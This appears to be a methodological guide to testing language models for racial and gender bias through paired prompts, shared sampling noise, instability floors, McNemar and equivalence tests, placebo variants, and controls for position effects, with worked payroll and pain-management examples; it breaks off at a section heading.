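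Fixing the seed can make outputs more similar without making them identical. In one story, researchers changed a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve. Both versions described the captain's voyage in search of an island in the same words, but then Lyra lost her crew and her family, while Maeve was reunited with a lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words of the story, but changing the ship's name led to a battle with a rival captain.

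Once one token differs, the model calculates every later probability from a different text. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), who independently developed a similar method, observe in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* that these small differences accumulate quickly. An extra word also shifts everything after it by one position, so stored noise that helped pick a verb in one text may help pick a noun in the other.

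Shared noise can make letters written for Greg and Jamal more alike, but the tester still has to compare their contents. If the writing model is more likely to give ten years of experience to Greg than to Jamal, reusing the noise won't remove that tendency, because it is in the model's probabilities.

### Direct and total effects in invented census records

Sometimes the tester wants to study the writing model's own tendencies. Chatzi and colleagues asked their two models to invent census records with ten details about each person. Each record gave age first, then sex, details of background and family, occupation, income, and finally education. After exclusions, they had 114 fictional people from Llama and 158 from Ministral.

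They then changed a person's sex and had the model rewrite what followed, using the stored noise. To measure the total effect of sex on income, they let everything after sex change, including occupation. To measure the direct effect, they kept every other detail before income and let the model rewrite only from income onward. If a male engineer became a female nurse with a lower income, the drop in income would count toward the total effect. For the direct effect, they would compare his income with that of a female engineer.

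With Llama, most of the men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most of the women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. Both effects were moderate, and the total effect varied more from person to person. The men and women in the original records had the same median income, so comparing medians would have missed the pattern.

The order of the details affects which ones stay fixed. Age comes before sex, so it never changes. Education comes after income, so even the "direct" comparison does not hold it fixed. The same model might give different results with a different order. The experiment also tests only how models write about people, not how they judge them.

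### Recovering noise from a human writer

Stored noise exists only if the tester's own program generated the text. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve students' essays while keeping them recognizable, but the essays had no stored noise. So they treated each essay as if a language model had written it. At each token, they randomly drew noise values from those that would have made the model choose the student's actual word. They then asked the model for a version that would earn a different grade, reusing the noise at an adjustable strength.

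They measured similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, and used a separate model to check whether each new version had earned the intended grade. Agreement on the grade could range from −1 to 1. Both rows for each type of text come from the same trained version of Llama:

| Text | Recovered noise | Similarity to the student's text | Agreement with the intended grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries by school students | Not used | 0.32 | 0.69 |
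| Summaries by school students | Used | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Essays by learners of English | Not used | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Essays by learners of English | Used | 0.48 | 0.40 |

On the essays, the noise more than doubled the similarity but made the model worse at producing the requested grade. A tester who used this method to rewrite a real applicant's cover letter in dialect could face the same trade-off. Strong noise would keep the letter close to the original, perhaps so close that little of the dialect appeared.

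The recovered noise is also partly a product of the method's assumptions. McNichols and colleagues point out that their method treats a text as written one token after another, whereas students plan and revise. They also note that using Gumbel noise is the researcher's choice.

### What the choice of noise can change

That choice matters for model-written text too. Different sampling methods can produce the same probabilities but respond differently when those probabilities change. One common method divides the line from 0 to 1 among the tokens in a fixed order, gives each a stretch as long as its probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains a random number. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the number is 0.58. B is picked, because its stretch runs from 0.3 to 0.6. If the probabilities become 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45, B's stretch runs from 0.2 to 0.55, so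 0.58 now gives C, even though B's probability rose by a larger proportion than C's. With Gumbel noise, the choice would never switch from B to C here. When Chatzi and colleagues tried the line method, reusing the random numbers kept the new texts closer to the originals than fresh numbers did, but less so than with Gumbel noise.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects to treating the Gumbel result as the only answer to what a model would have written. In his view, a tester who wants to know what the model might have written under another prompt can run it on that prompt. The Gumbel method adds a preference for outputs close to the original, which is useful for some purposes and unhelpful for others.

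How much this dispute matters depends on what the tester reports. Suppose the payroll model has a 50% chance of shortlisting a certain résumé under Greg's name and a 40% chance under Jamal's. The noise for the two answers could be related in several ways:

| Noise for the two answers | Only Greg shortlisted | Only Jamal shortlisted | Flip rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 20% | 50% | 10 points |
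| Shared Gumbel noise | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10 points |
| Arranged to disagree as often as possible | 50% | 40% | 90% | 10 points |

The gap is the same in every row, so a tester who wants only the average can use whichever method gives the smallest standard error. But the flip rate ranges from 10% to 90%, so a tester who reports it has to explain how they handled the noise. Similarly, the model's probabilities alone don't determine whether the statement "Jamal would have been shortlisted if his name had been Greg" is true of any particular run.

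### Sharing noise between the tested model's answers

In the table, the gap's standard error over 200 such résumés is 4.9 percentage points with independent noise and 2.1 with shared Gumbel noise. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, measured how much shared noise reduces the number of samples needed to compare different models on the same questions. On multiple-choice questions in computer science, comparing two Llama models of different sizes equally accurately took 40% fewer samples with shared noise. The reduction reached 75% for closely related models and was essentially zero for very different ones.

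A paired bias test runs one model on two nearly identical prompts, so the probabilities should usually be close and a good saving is plausible. The saving will probably be smaller if the model writes out its reasoning before answering, since the two chains of reasoning can diverge as the captains' stories did.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues also found that sharing noise can change a ranking. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, choose between answers from six versions of Llama. An 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place with independent noise, but the original ranked first alone when the noise was shared. This can happen because a win rate, like a flip rate, depends on how the two answers vary together, while a difference in average scores does not. The effect matters when a tester asks a model to compare two separately generated texts.

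All of this requires control over the sampler or access to the token probabilities, and Beckers notes that the most popular commercial models do not allow the necessary changes. If a service does reveal the probabilities and the answer is a single token, yes or no, it is better to read the 50% and the 40% directly, which requires no random numbers.

### Why temperature 0 can still give different answers

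A tester who can't control the sampler might set the temperature to 0. Outputs can still vary at this setting, though in theory it removes chance. In *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, Chugh reports a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All 80 were identical for the first 102 tokens.

Part of the explanation is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

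In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), researchers at Thinking Machines Lab attribute the varying order to the changing load on the server. Many people assume that it varies because a graphics chip does thousands of calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab argued in 2025 that this is rarely the cause. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch. As *LLM-42* (2026) explains, the chip divides up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch, so the same résumé can produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. Even when the calculation is repeatable for a given batch, a customer cannot choose which batch a request joins.

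Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested whether batching changes a model's most likely next token. When they ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, twice on the same texts, one text at a time, that token never changed. When they ran the texts in batches of 32, it changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%). All 62 changes came at steps where the top two tokens were nearly tied, and such steps made up 4.3% of the total.

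Even a rate of 0.19% can affect many answers, because each answer has many tokens and one change can redirect the rest. In a version of the model that the researchers had trained on mathematics problems, 53.8% of answers differed in at least one place when the batch size was 32 instead of one, though the answers averaged only about 120 tokens. Larger models may behave differently.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a seed addresses the randomness of sampling, while differences in the arithmetic require changes to the software that runs the model. These differences shift the token probabilities, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), so they matter above temperature 0 as well. Even with the same stored noise, a slightly different probability can change which token is chosen.

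A tester who runs an open model can fix the problem, but the fixes need more memory or run more slowly. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changes when they used more precise numbers, which takes about twice the memory and computing. Special software can also make the results independent of the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that such software gave identical output in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model. It cut the amount of text processed per second by about 61.5%, though a later version reduced that loss to about 34%. Sending one request at a time to one's own machine is slower but needs no special software.

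Checking only one text length may miss the effect of batching on a model's results. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching made no difference for texts of 512 tokens, but it did for texts of 384 tokens in batches of 8 and 16.

On a commercial service, the tester can at least send the 400 requests in random order to keep the batches from correlating with the names. If all the white variants go out on a quiet Sunday and all the Black ones on a busy Monday, any effect of the load becomes a confound. Random order turns that effect into noise. Borderline résumés are probably the most affected, because a rounding difference can change the decision when yes and no are nearly tied.

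Temperature 0 also changes what the test measures. If the model has a 55% chance of saying yes to Greg and a 52% chance of saying yes to Jamal, it shortlists both at temperature 0 and the gap disappears. If the chances are 51% and 49%, it shortlists only Greg, and a difference of two percentage points becomes a difference of 100. The tester should therefore use the same temperature as the real screening product, if it is known.

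### One seed is a sample of one

A fixed seed makes a result repeatable, so others can check it. But running the payroll test ten times with the same seed, and getting a gap of −2.1 points every time, is no better evidence than running it once, because every run uses the same duties and the same random draws. Another seed would have selected different ones. Chatzi and colleagues generated their census records with three seeds, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues repeated each question with ten, even though they were already sharing the noise between models.

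Reusing one seed for every résumé is a worse mistake. Suppose each of 200 résumés has a 50% chance of a favorable answer under Greg's name and a 40% chance under Jamal's. The model answers with a single token, and the tester restarts the same seed before each call. Every résumé then gets the same random draw, so every pair comes out the same way. One seed in ten would show a gap of 100 points, and the other nine would show none. Real résumés vary, so the results would be less extreme, but the random variation would still not average out across the 200 pairs as it should.

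The two variants of résumé 117 should therefore share a seed that no other résumé uses. For a second round, the tester can give every pair a new seed and average the results. Changing the seed for the task pool instead produces 200 new résumés, so the tester can also check whether the gap depends on the duties drawn the first time. The tester should choose all the seeds before seeing any scores and report the results from every one, because someone who tries ten seeds and keeps only the most striking result can find a gap where there is none.

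## Separating an effect from the model's own inconsistency

The payroll tester has now run all 200 pairs. The model made different shortlisting decisions under the two names in 30 of them, a flip rate of 15%. Some of those 30 pairs would probably have received different decisions even with the same name on both versions. The tester needs to know how often that happens and whether using different names raises the rate.

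### Measuring the instability floor

To find out, the tester can run one version several times. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this with FairMedAgent, a program they built to test whether AI systems treat patients differently. It takes a model through a whole hospital visit, in which the model judges how urgent the case is, orders tests, reassesses the patient, prescribes, and writes up the visit. Ten runs of a case give 45 pairs. The instability floor is the share of those pairs in which a decision differs, averaged over cases.

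The overall floor was 8.7%, but it varied widely by decision. The decision on whether to move the patient to intensive care changed in 2.2% of pairs, while the decision on whether to be cautious about controlled substances changed in 17.9%. The researchers gave the model no criteria for the second decision, so some of its floor may reflect a vague question. Most of the disagreement came from a few close calls, and all ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. A tester should therefore report a floor for each decision and use enough cases. An earlier attempt with only four cases gave an overall floor of 13.6%, and two of the six decisions appeared never to change.

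A floor measured on one model also does not reliably predict another model's floor. Of the six models, the two smallest whose sizes are known had the lowest and highest floors, 2.5% and 23.7%. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), which used multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, only 0.52% of 1.19 million answers changed on a second run.

Running each version five times and taking the majority decision lowered the floor of Bellibatlu and colleagues' main model by 39%. But this measures a system that takes a majority vote, so if the real screening product runs the model only once, the higher single-run floor applies to its applicants.

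### Why the flip rate is a poor guide

It is tempting to subtract the floor from the flip rate and treat the remainder as the effect of the name. The arithmetic does not work that way. Suppose the model shortlists a résumé with probability $p_0$ under the white name and $p_1$ under the Black name. Two runs under the white name disagree if one is a yes and the other a no, which happens with probability $f_0 = 2p_0(1-p_0)$. For two runs under the Black name, the probability is $f_1 = 2p_1(1-p_1)$. These are the two floors. The expected flip rate between the names is

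$$d = p_0(1-p_1) + p_1(1-p_0) = p_0 + p_1 - 2p_0p_1$$

The average of the two floors is $p_0 + p_1 - p_0^2 - p_1^2$. Subtracting it from $d$ leaves $p_0^2 - 2p_0p_1 + p_1^2$, which is the square of the difference between the probabilities. Writing $\delta$ for $p_1 - p_0$,

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}(f_0 + f_1) + \delta^2$$

Bellibatlu and colleagues derived this identity for independent runs. Because the effect enters as a square, a ten-point effect adds only one percentage point to the flip rate:

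| Chance of a yes, white name | Chance of a yes, Black name | Floor, white name | Floor, Black name | Expected flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 48% | 42% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 18% | 32% | 26% |

In the second row, the name changes the applicant's chances by ten points, yet the flip rate equals the floor for the white name. In the third row, the flip rate is below that floor, and in the last row it is eight points above, although the effect is no larger. A flip rate within the floor is therefore not evidence of fairness, and a tester who measures the floor under only one name can be misled in either direction. Measuring the floor under both names fixes this, but the remaining excess of one point is too small to detect with 200 pairs, where a flip rate of 15% has a standard error of 2.5 points.

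A high flip rate is not by itself evidence of bias either, because a model can change its decisions even when the prompt stays the same. In a small pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran four cases once under each of several patient descriptions and compared 24 decisions. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes, changed six of them, and running the original description a second time changed five. Some of the 24 comparisons also involved differently worded requests, because the researchers had reworded one of the originals after the model declined it. They made no claim about bias from the pilot.

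### Testing the direction of the changes

A better test uses the direction of each split. If the name has no effect, a split pair is equally likely to favor either name, like a coin toss. McNemar's test ignores the 170 pairs that agree and asks whether the other 30 are more lopsided than coin tosses would usually be. Suppose that 21 of the payroll clerks made the shortlist only under the white name and 9 only under the Black name. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

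$$p = 2\sum_{k=21}^{30}\binom{30}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{30} \approx 0.043$$

By the usual 5% standard, this is evidence of an effect, and the estimated gap is 12 in 200, or six percentage points against the Black names. A split of 17 to 13 would have given the same 15% flip rate, but a $p$ of about 0.58. The test needs only one run of each version and no estimate of the floor.

The test can miss effects that run in opposite directions in different documents, because they cancel. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated this with 300 cases. When changing the patient raised the chance of a yes by ten points in every case, the test detected the effect 94% of the time, compared with 44% when there were only 100 cases. When the change raised the chance by ten points in half the cases and lowered it by ten in the others, the test gave a positive result only 5% of the time, about the rate expected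 from false alarms. The flip rates in the two simulations were nearly the same, at 12.2% and 11.7%.

In the *PNAS* study of résumés, opposite gaps in male- and female-dominated occupations cancelled out. A tester who suspects such a pattern can divide the documents into groups beforehand and test each group separately. For the payroll clerks, the groups could be weak, borderline and strong résumés.

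If the effects follow no known pattern, the tester has to estimate them one résumé at a time. For a résumé with about a 50% chance of making the shortlist, the tester would need about 390 runs under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point effect.

Yes-or-no decisions also leave out how confident the model is. Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, point out that a model can give two groups the same answers but be more confident about one of them. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found a difference in confidence when they asked an open model, Qwen3-32B, whether the subjects of short biographies were professors or nurses. They swapped all the gendered words and measured the change in the log-odds of "professor", which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse".

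Changing the person described from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds by about 0.5, enough to reduce a 50% chance to 38%. Yet the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a harmless rewording did, because most of the model's answers had probabilities too far from 50% for a small shift to reverse them. The payroll tester should likewise analyze both the 0-to-100 scores and the shortlist.

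### Counting résumés and names instead of calls

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. If the tester runs each of the 200 résumés under ten pairs of names, there are 2,000 pairs, but the ten from one résumé tend to resemble one another. A standard correction estimates how many independent observations the data are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of observations, $m$ is the number from each document, and $\rho$ measures how alike observations from the same document are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). Even a small $\rho$ matters when $m$ is large. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages influence a model's judgements, had 8,387 observations on 63 items, about 133 per item. With $\rho$ at 0.066, they carried only as much information as about 870 independent observations.

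The simplest solution for the payroll test is to average the gaps within each résumé and analyze the 200 averages. This accounts for variation between résumés but not between names, so a single unusual name such as Tkeyah can still produce the whole gap. A statistical model can account for both by letting the gap vary between résumés and between pairs of names. Letting only the average score vary is not enough, because pairing has already removed differences in average score.

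### Correcting for many comparisons

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm up to one time in twenty when there is no effect. A tester who compares seven groups with white men on three outcomes makes 21 comparisons and should expect about one false alarm even from a fair model.

Two corrections are common. Holm's method limits the chance of making any false claim. With $m$ comparisons, the smallest $p$-value must be below $0.05/m$, the next below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and testing stops at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of claimed effects that are false. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest $p$-value is no greater than $0.05k/m$, and accepts the effects with the $k$ smallest $p$-values.

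The payroll result is fragile by either method. If the tester had also compared men's and women's names and found no significant difference, the 0.043 for race would no longer be significant, because the smaller of two $p$-values would have to be below 0.025. The tester should choose the main comparison before seeing the data and count every comparison, including those left out of the report.

Neither correction can fix a test based on a wrong assumption. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method to 330 tests of whether a flip rate was above 5%, a level it attributed to errors in reading the model's answers. If a model's floor is really 10%, such a test will find an "effect" given enough cases, even if the model ignores names completely.

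### Showing that a gap is small

When a test finds no gap, the first thing to check is how small a gap it could have detected. The smallest effect a test detects 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, is about 2.8 standard errors. For the difference in shortlisting rates, the standard error is roughly √(flip rate / number of pairs). With a 15% flip rate and 200 pairs, it is 2.7 percentage points, so the smallest detectable gap is 7.7 points. At the same flip rate, detecting a two-point gap would take about 2,900 pairs. Published tests that find small effects use samples of about this size. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used between 766 and 2,500 pairs for each attribute and detected gaps of 1.5 to 6.0 points.

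A test that can detect only large gaps cannot support the claim that a system is fair. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. In many such comparisons, the lack of a significant difference means only that the sample was too small.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first sets a margin, the largest acceptable gap, and assumes that the true gap is at least that large until the data show otherwise. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin. In practice, the tester checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin.

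Suppose the payroll scores show a gap of −0.4 points with a standard error of 0.4. The 90% interval runs from −1.1 to 0.3, so the tester can rule out a two-point gap in either direction, but not a one-point gap. Now suppose the gap in shortlisting is −1 percentage point with a standard error of 2.7. The 90% interval runs from −5.5 to 3.5, so a gap of five percentage points remains possible. Neither result is statistically significant, but only the first is good evidence that any gap is small.

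*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends equivalence tests for regulators because they require a company to show that a disparity is within the legal tolerance. With an ordinary test, a company can pass by collecting too little data, and one with millions of records can fail over a trivial gap. The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, so the tester should choose it before seeing the data and explain why a smaller gap would be acceptable.

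### Placebo variants

A floor measures how much answers vary when the text stays the same, not how much they vary after an irrelevant edit. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, some small models changed at most 4.2% of their choices on a second run, but 38% to 73% of their answers when the options appeared in a different order. A placebo variant measures this sensitivity to irrelevant edits.

Yang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model from 2025, on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time, while a placebo edit, which reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, changed it 14.1% of the time. Without the placebo, the first figure would look like serious bias.

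The placebo edit should change about as much text as the real edit. In one test, rewording 5% of a document changed 6% of the answers, and rewording 60% changed 14%. A tester who compares a two-word name swap with a rewritten paragraph will underestimate the name's effect.

Yang and colleagues then reanalyzed a study reporting that models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They tested four kinds of edit on three medical decisions with two Llama models, for 24 combinations. In 14 of these, the edit changed the answers more than running the same text again did. Only two of the 14 still showed a larger change when the edit was compared with a rewording of matching length.

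To check that their method was not too strict, they swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The answer changed in 87% and 96% of cases. They also made patients one year older and asked the same question. For the smaller model, four of five measures correctly showed no effect, and the fifth was borderline.

Most of these comparisons measure how much the answers move but ignore the direction. A rewording may help some patients and hurt others, while a change of gender may move the answers by the same amount but always against women. Only the second is bias, and it can be real even if it is no larger than the effect of a rewording. The biographies of professors and nurses show a small but consistent shift. Rewording can also change a document's medical meaning by accident, which makes the placebo too strong. Yang and colleagues therefore caution that a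 null result in their framework does not necessarily mean there is no effect.

The most natural placebo for a name swap is another name from the same group. The payroll tester can replace Greg Baker with Todd Walsh, calculate the average gap across all the résumés, and repeat this with many pairs of white men's names. If those gaps are usually between −1.5 and 1.5 points, a gap of −2 between white and Black names is unusual, but a gap of −1 is not. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* similarly divided names of the same race and sex into made-up groups to see how often its method found a difference where none should exist.

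Other placebos test for narrower effects. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave some patients an irrelevant detail, their eye color, and others an invented nationality, to see how the model reacts to a rare word. *When Names Change Verdicts* substituted random words of the same length, 20 times for each case. But a random word can turn a sentence into nonsense, which may change a model's output more than a different name would.

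### Planted disparities

A test may also be unable to detect a real disparity. To check for this, the tester can plant a disparity of known size and see whether the analysis detects it.

The payroll tester could run the 200 white variants twice. Any difference between the runs is noise, because the text is the same. A program then picks 12 résumés that made the shortlist in the second run and changes them to rejections, which plants a gap of six percentage points. The tester applies McNemar's test, repeats the exercise 1,000 times with different picks, and counts how often the test finds the gap. If the test finds it only half the time, finding nothing in the real data would be weak evidence against a six-point gap. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* recovered a large planted disparity well but could not reliably detect small ones.

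Changing the results afterwards checks only the analysis, and would not reveal that the model gives nearly everyone the same score. To detect that, the tester has to plant a difference in the documents, such as a missing qualification. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), a test of three models on résumés, included a check that the models could recognize real differences in candidates' quality. The study then used weaker candidates, a more casual prompt and language about "culture fit" to try to provoke bias, but the effects of race and gender stayed very small. Because the models had shown they could tell candidates apart, this is better evidence against bias than a null result alone.

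### A pain-management audit

An audit from November 2026 combines most of these methods. Doctors in the United States have long given Black and Hispanic patients less pain treatment than white patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They described each patient as a man or woman of one of four races, using either a label or a name, and compared each identity with a white man in the same case. Where the service allowed it, they ran both versions with the same random seed.

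The first study used six cases of acute pain and four open models small enough to run on a single workstation. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models mostly copied it, two of them every time. A copied rating can't reveal bias, so the researchers removed the ratings and described the patient's behavior instead. After correction, no difference between any group and white men was statistically significant.

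Two details show how easily this study could have misled a careless reader. One model, Gemma 3 12B, rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for white men when names were the only cue. Almost all of that difference came from one of the two white men's names. The other groups averaged 0.133 points above Greg Baker but only 0.010 above Todd Walsh. With Greg Baker as the only white man, the study might have reported a bias against white men. (Young and Matthews did not test the difference between the two names formally, so they treat this explanation as a hypothesis.)

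With labels, Gemma's decision on strong opioids changed in 17.9% of pairs when the researchers ran the same text with different seeds, but in only 5.7% when they changed the patient and kept the seed. The second figure is lower because keeping the seed removed much of the noise. When the patient and the seed both changed, the decision changed in 19.3% of pairs, close to the 17.9% floor. A tester should measure the floor and the flip rate in the same way before comparing them.

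Six cases were also too few to test properly whether the results apply to other cases. The researchers' case-level test averages the differences within each case, then calculates how often an equally large overall average would appear if the sign of each case's difference were random. With six cases, there are only 64 possible patterns of signs, so the smallest possible $p$-value is 2/64, or 0.031. Holm's method with seven comparisons requires a value below 0.007, so no effect could have passed, however large.

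The second study therefore added 50 cases written by a clinician and tested 24 configurations of 17 models, including versions with reasoning switched on and off. Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a $p$-value below 0.05, but none remained significant after correction for the false discovery rate across the whole study. When the researchers instead applied Holm's method separately to each set of seven comparisons, six differences remained significant. In all six, the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than a white man's or offered the Black patient an opioid more often.

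The equivalence tests show how much the study can rule out, and the answer differs by outcome:

| Outcome | What the data can rule out |
|---|---|
| Pain severity, six cases | Differences of one point or more on a scale from 0 to 10 |
| Strong opioid, six cases | Only differences larger than about 20 percentage points |
| Pain severity, 50 cases | Differences of more than about a quarter of a point |
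| Opioid offered, 50 cases | Differences of ten percentage points or more in 229 of 238 comparisons |

The severity result is strong evidence that these models do not rate pain much lower for any of the groups when they read short cases like these. A quarter of a point is far below the two-point change that patients with chronic pain typically regard as important. However, some of the agreement is uninformative. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, gave each of the first six cases a single rating that did not change with the patient or the seed, so it would have passed any test of equal treatment on those ratings.

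The opioid result is weaker. The first study could have missed a gap of 20 percentage points. The second study narrowed the range of possible gaps, but its cases left little room for disagreement. The clinician's reference answer was to offer an opioid in all 50 cases, and nine of the 17 configurations tested on them offered one to white men at least 95% of the time. The study could easily have missed a bias that appears only in close decisions. Young and Matthews report that they detected no difference in opioid decisions, and do not claim to have shown that there is none. They also finalized their hypotheses after seeing the first study's results, so they describe the analysis as exploratory.

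The null result also applies only to the tested configurations. Across the models, the share of white male patients who received the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%. Turning on reasoning in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lowered the share of patients it offered an opioid by 9 to 13 percentage points. A hospital that changes the model or its settings would need to run the test again.

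## How the question put to the model changes the result

The payroll tester's résumés now differ only in the name, and the tester could ask the model for a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two applicants. Both variants get the same question, so it can't directly favor either one, but it can magnify or hide a small preference. If the model sees the applicants side by side, they also differ in position, because one has to come first.

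### One preference, six questions

Suppose a Black name lowers any applicant's underlying score in the payroll model by 0.3 points out of 100, and the model's answers contain no random variation. As before, the résumés average 70 points with a standard deviation of 12, and the model shortlists anyone with 70 or more. When ties are allowed, it declares one if two applicants' scores are less than a point apart.

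| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 100, with decimals | Black names score 0.3 points lower |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | The rating differs for about three résumés in 200 |
| Shortlist, yes or no | The decision differs for about two résumés in 200 |
| Pick the better of the two variants, ties allowed | All 200 pairs tie |
| Pick the better variant, no ties | The white name wins all 200 |
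| The same, but the model adds a point for whoever comes first | Whoever comes first wins all 200 |

All the answers reflect the same small preference, but only the first shows how small it is. A tester who saw only the fifth would report total discrimination.

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) reports a milder version of this contrast in real models. Each of 22 models read 700 job descriptions, each with two résumés for that occupation, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. The model picked the better candidate, then chose again with the names swapped. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and this preference was statistically significant in every model. When they rated the same résumés one at a time from 1 to 10, women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no model's difference was significant after correction.

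Yes-or-no questions can hide even large differences in how a model scores résumés. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, added and removed qualifications in synthetic résumés, as Castleman and colleagues had done, and gave them to four open models. Removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé lowered one model's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, and adding three preferred ones raised it to 81.2, but the model shortlisted all three versions every time. A yes-or-no question that doesn't detect three missing requirements is unlikely to detect the effect of changing a name.

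The result also depends on whether the outcome is desirable. In a second study, reported in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for something desirable, such as a promotion or a mortgage, or something undesirable, such as a layoff or an eviction. The models chose the woman for 56.4% of the desirable outcomes. If they simply favored women, they should have chosen the man about as often for the undesirable outcomes, but they chose him 51.3% of the time. A test limited to hiring decisions would therefore not predict how the same model chooses whom to dismiss.

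Changing one word in a question can also turn it from a request for a decision into a request for a forecast. Bhargava and colleagues asked about each scenario twice, once about who was *likely* to get the better outcome and once about who *should* get it. When the two people differed in race, Claude Opus 4.6 gave them different outcomes in 82% of scenarios when asked what was likely, but in 32% when asked what should happen. Someone who asks "Which applicant will get the interview?" may therefore be measuring how the model predicts employers will act.

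### Who comes first

In Rozado's hiring experiment, the position of a résumé mattered more than the sex of the applicant. The models picked the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly favored whoever came first. Each sex came first equally often, so this preference could not produce the gap between men and women, but it could easily produce a racial gap in a test that always lists the white applicant first.

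In their main runs, Bhargava and colleagues always listed the more privileged person first, and in hiring and housing they told the model to select one person. With this setup, Claude Sonnet 4.6's unequal decisions averaged +0.61 on a scale from −1, where the marginalized person is always favored, to +1, where the privileged person always is. When they reversed the order, they found that all six of their models favored whoever came first.

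Running both orders lets a tester separate the two effects. Let $D_1$ be the share of pairs that Greg wins minus the share that Jamal wins when Greg comes first, and let $D_2$ be the same difference when Jamal comes first. Then

$$\text{effect of the name} = \frac{D_1 + D_2}{2}, \qquad \text{effect of position} = \frac{D_1 - D_2}{2}$$

Suppose Greg wins 170 of the 200 payroll pairs when he comes first, and Jamal wins 180 when he comes first. Then $D_1$ is +0.70 and $D_2$ is −0.80, so the position effect is 0.75 and the name effect is −0.05, slightly in Jamal's favor. A test that always put Greg first would have appeared to show an enormous bias against Jamal. For Sonnet 4.6's hiring decisions, the same calculation gave +0.80 for position and −0.11 for identity, a slight lean toward the marginalized candidate.

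Averaging over both orders removes the position bias, but it can't recover the information lost to it. In the payroll example, the model picked whoever came first, regardless of the order, in at least 150 of the 200 pairs. Those pairs show only that any preference between the names was too weak to overcome the effect of order.

The direction of the position effect also varies. The models that Roy and colleagues tested favored candidates who came later. One picked the stronger of two résumés 58% more often when it came second, and two of the four chose the weaker résumé more often than not when the stronger one came first. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found that models favor the first option when all the options are good and later options when all are worse. This might help explain why the two hiring studies disagree, though nobody has tested it on their résumés.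 Because the direction varies, a tester can't measure the position effect once and subtract it from every later result.

When a model is forced to choose, always picking the option in the same position may indicate indifference. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reached this conclusion about forced choices in general, and reported that the pattern is less common in larger models.

A candidate's label can affect the model's choice, just as position can. Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" for every man and "Candidate B" for every woman. The models could no longer tell which candidate was the man, but they still picked him 52.3% of the time. The difference disappeared when men and women took turns at being Candidate A.

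### What happens when the model may not call a tie

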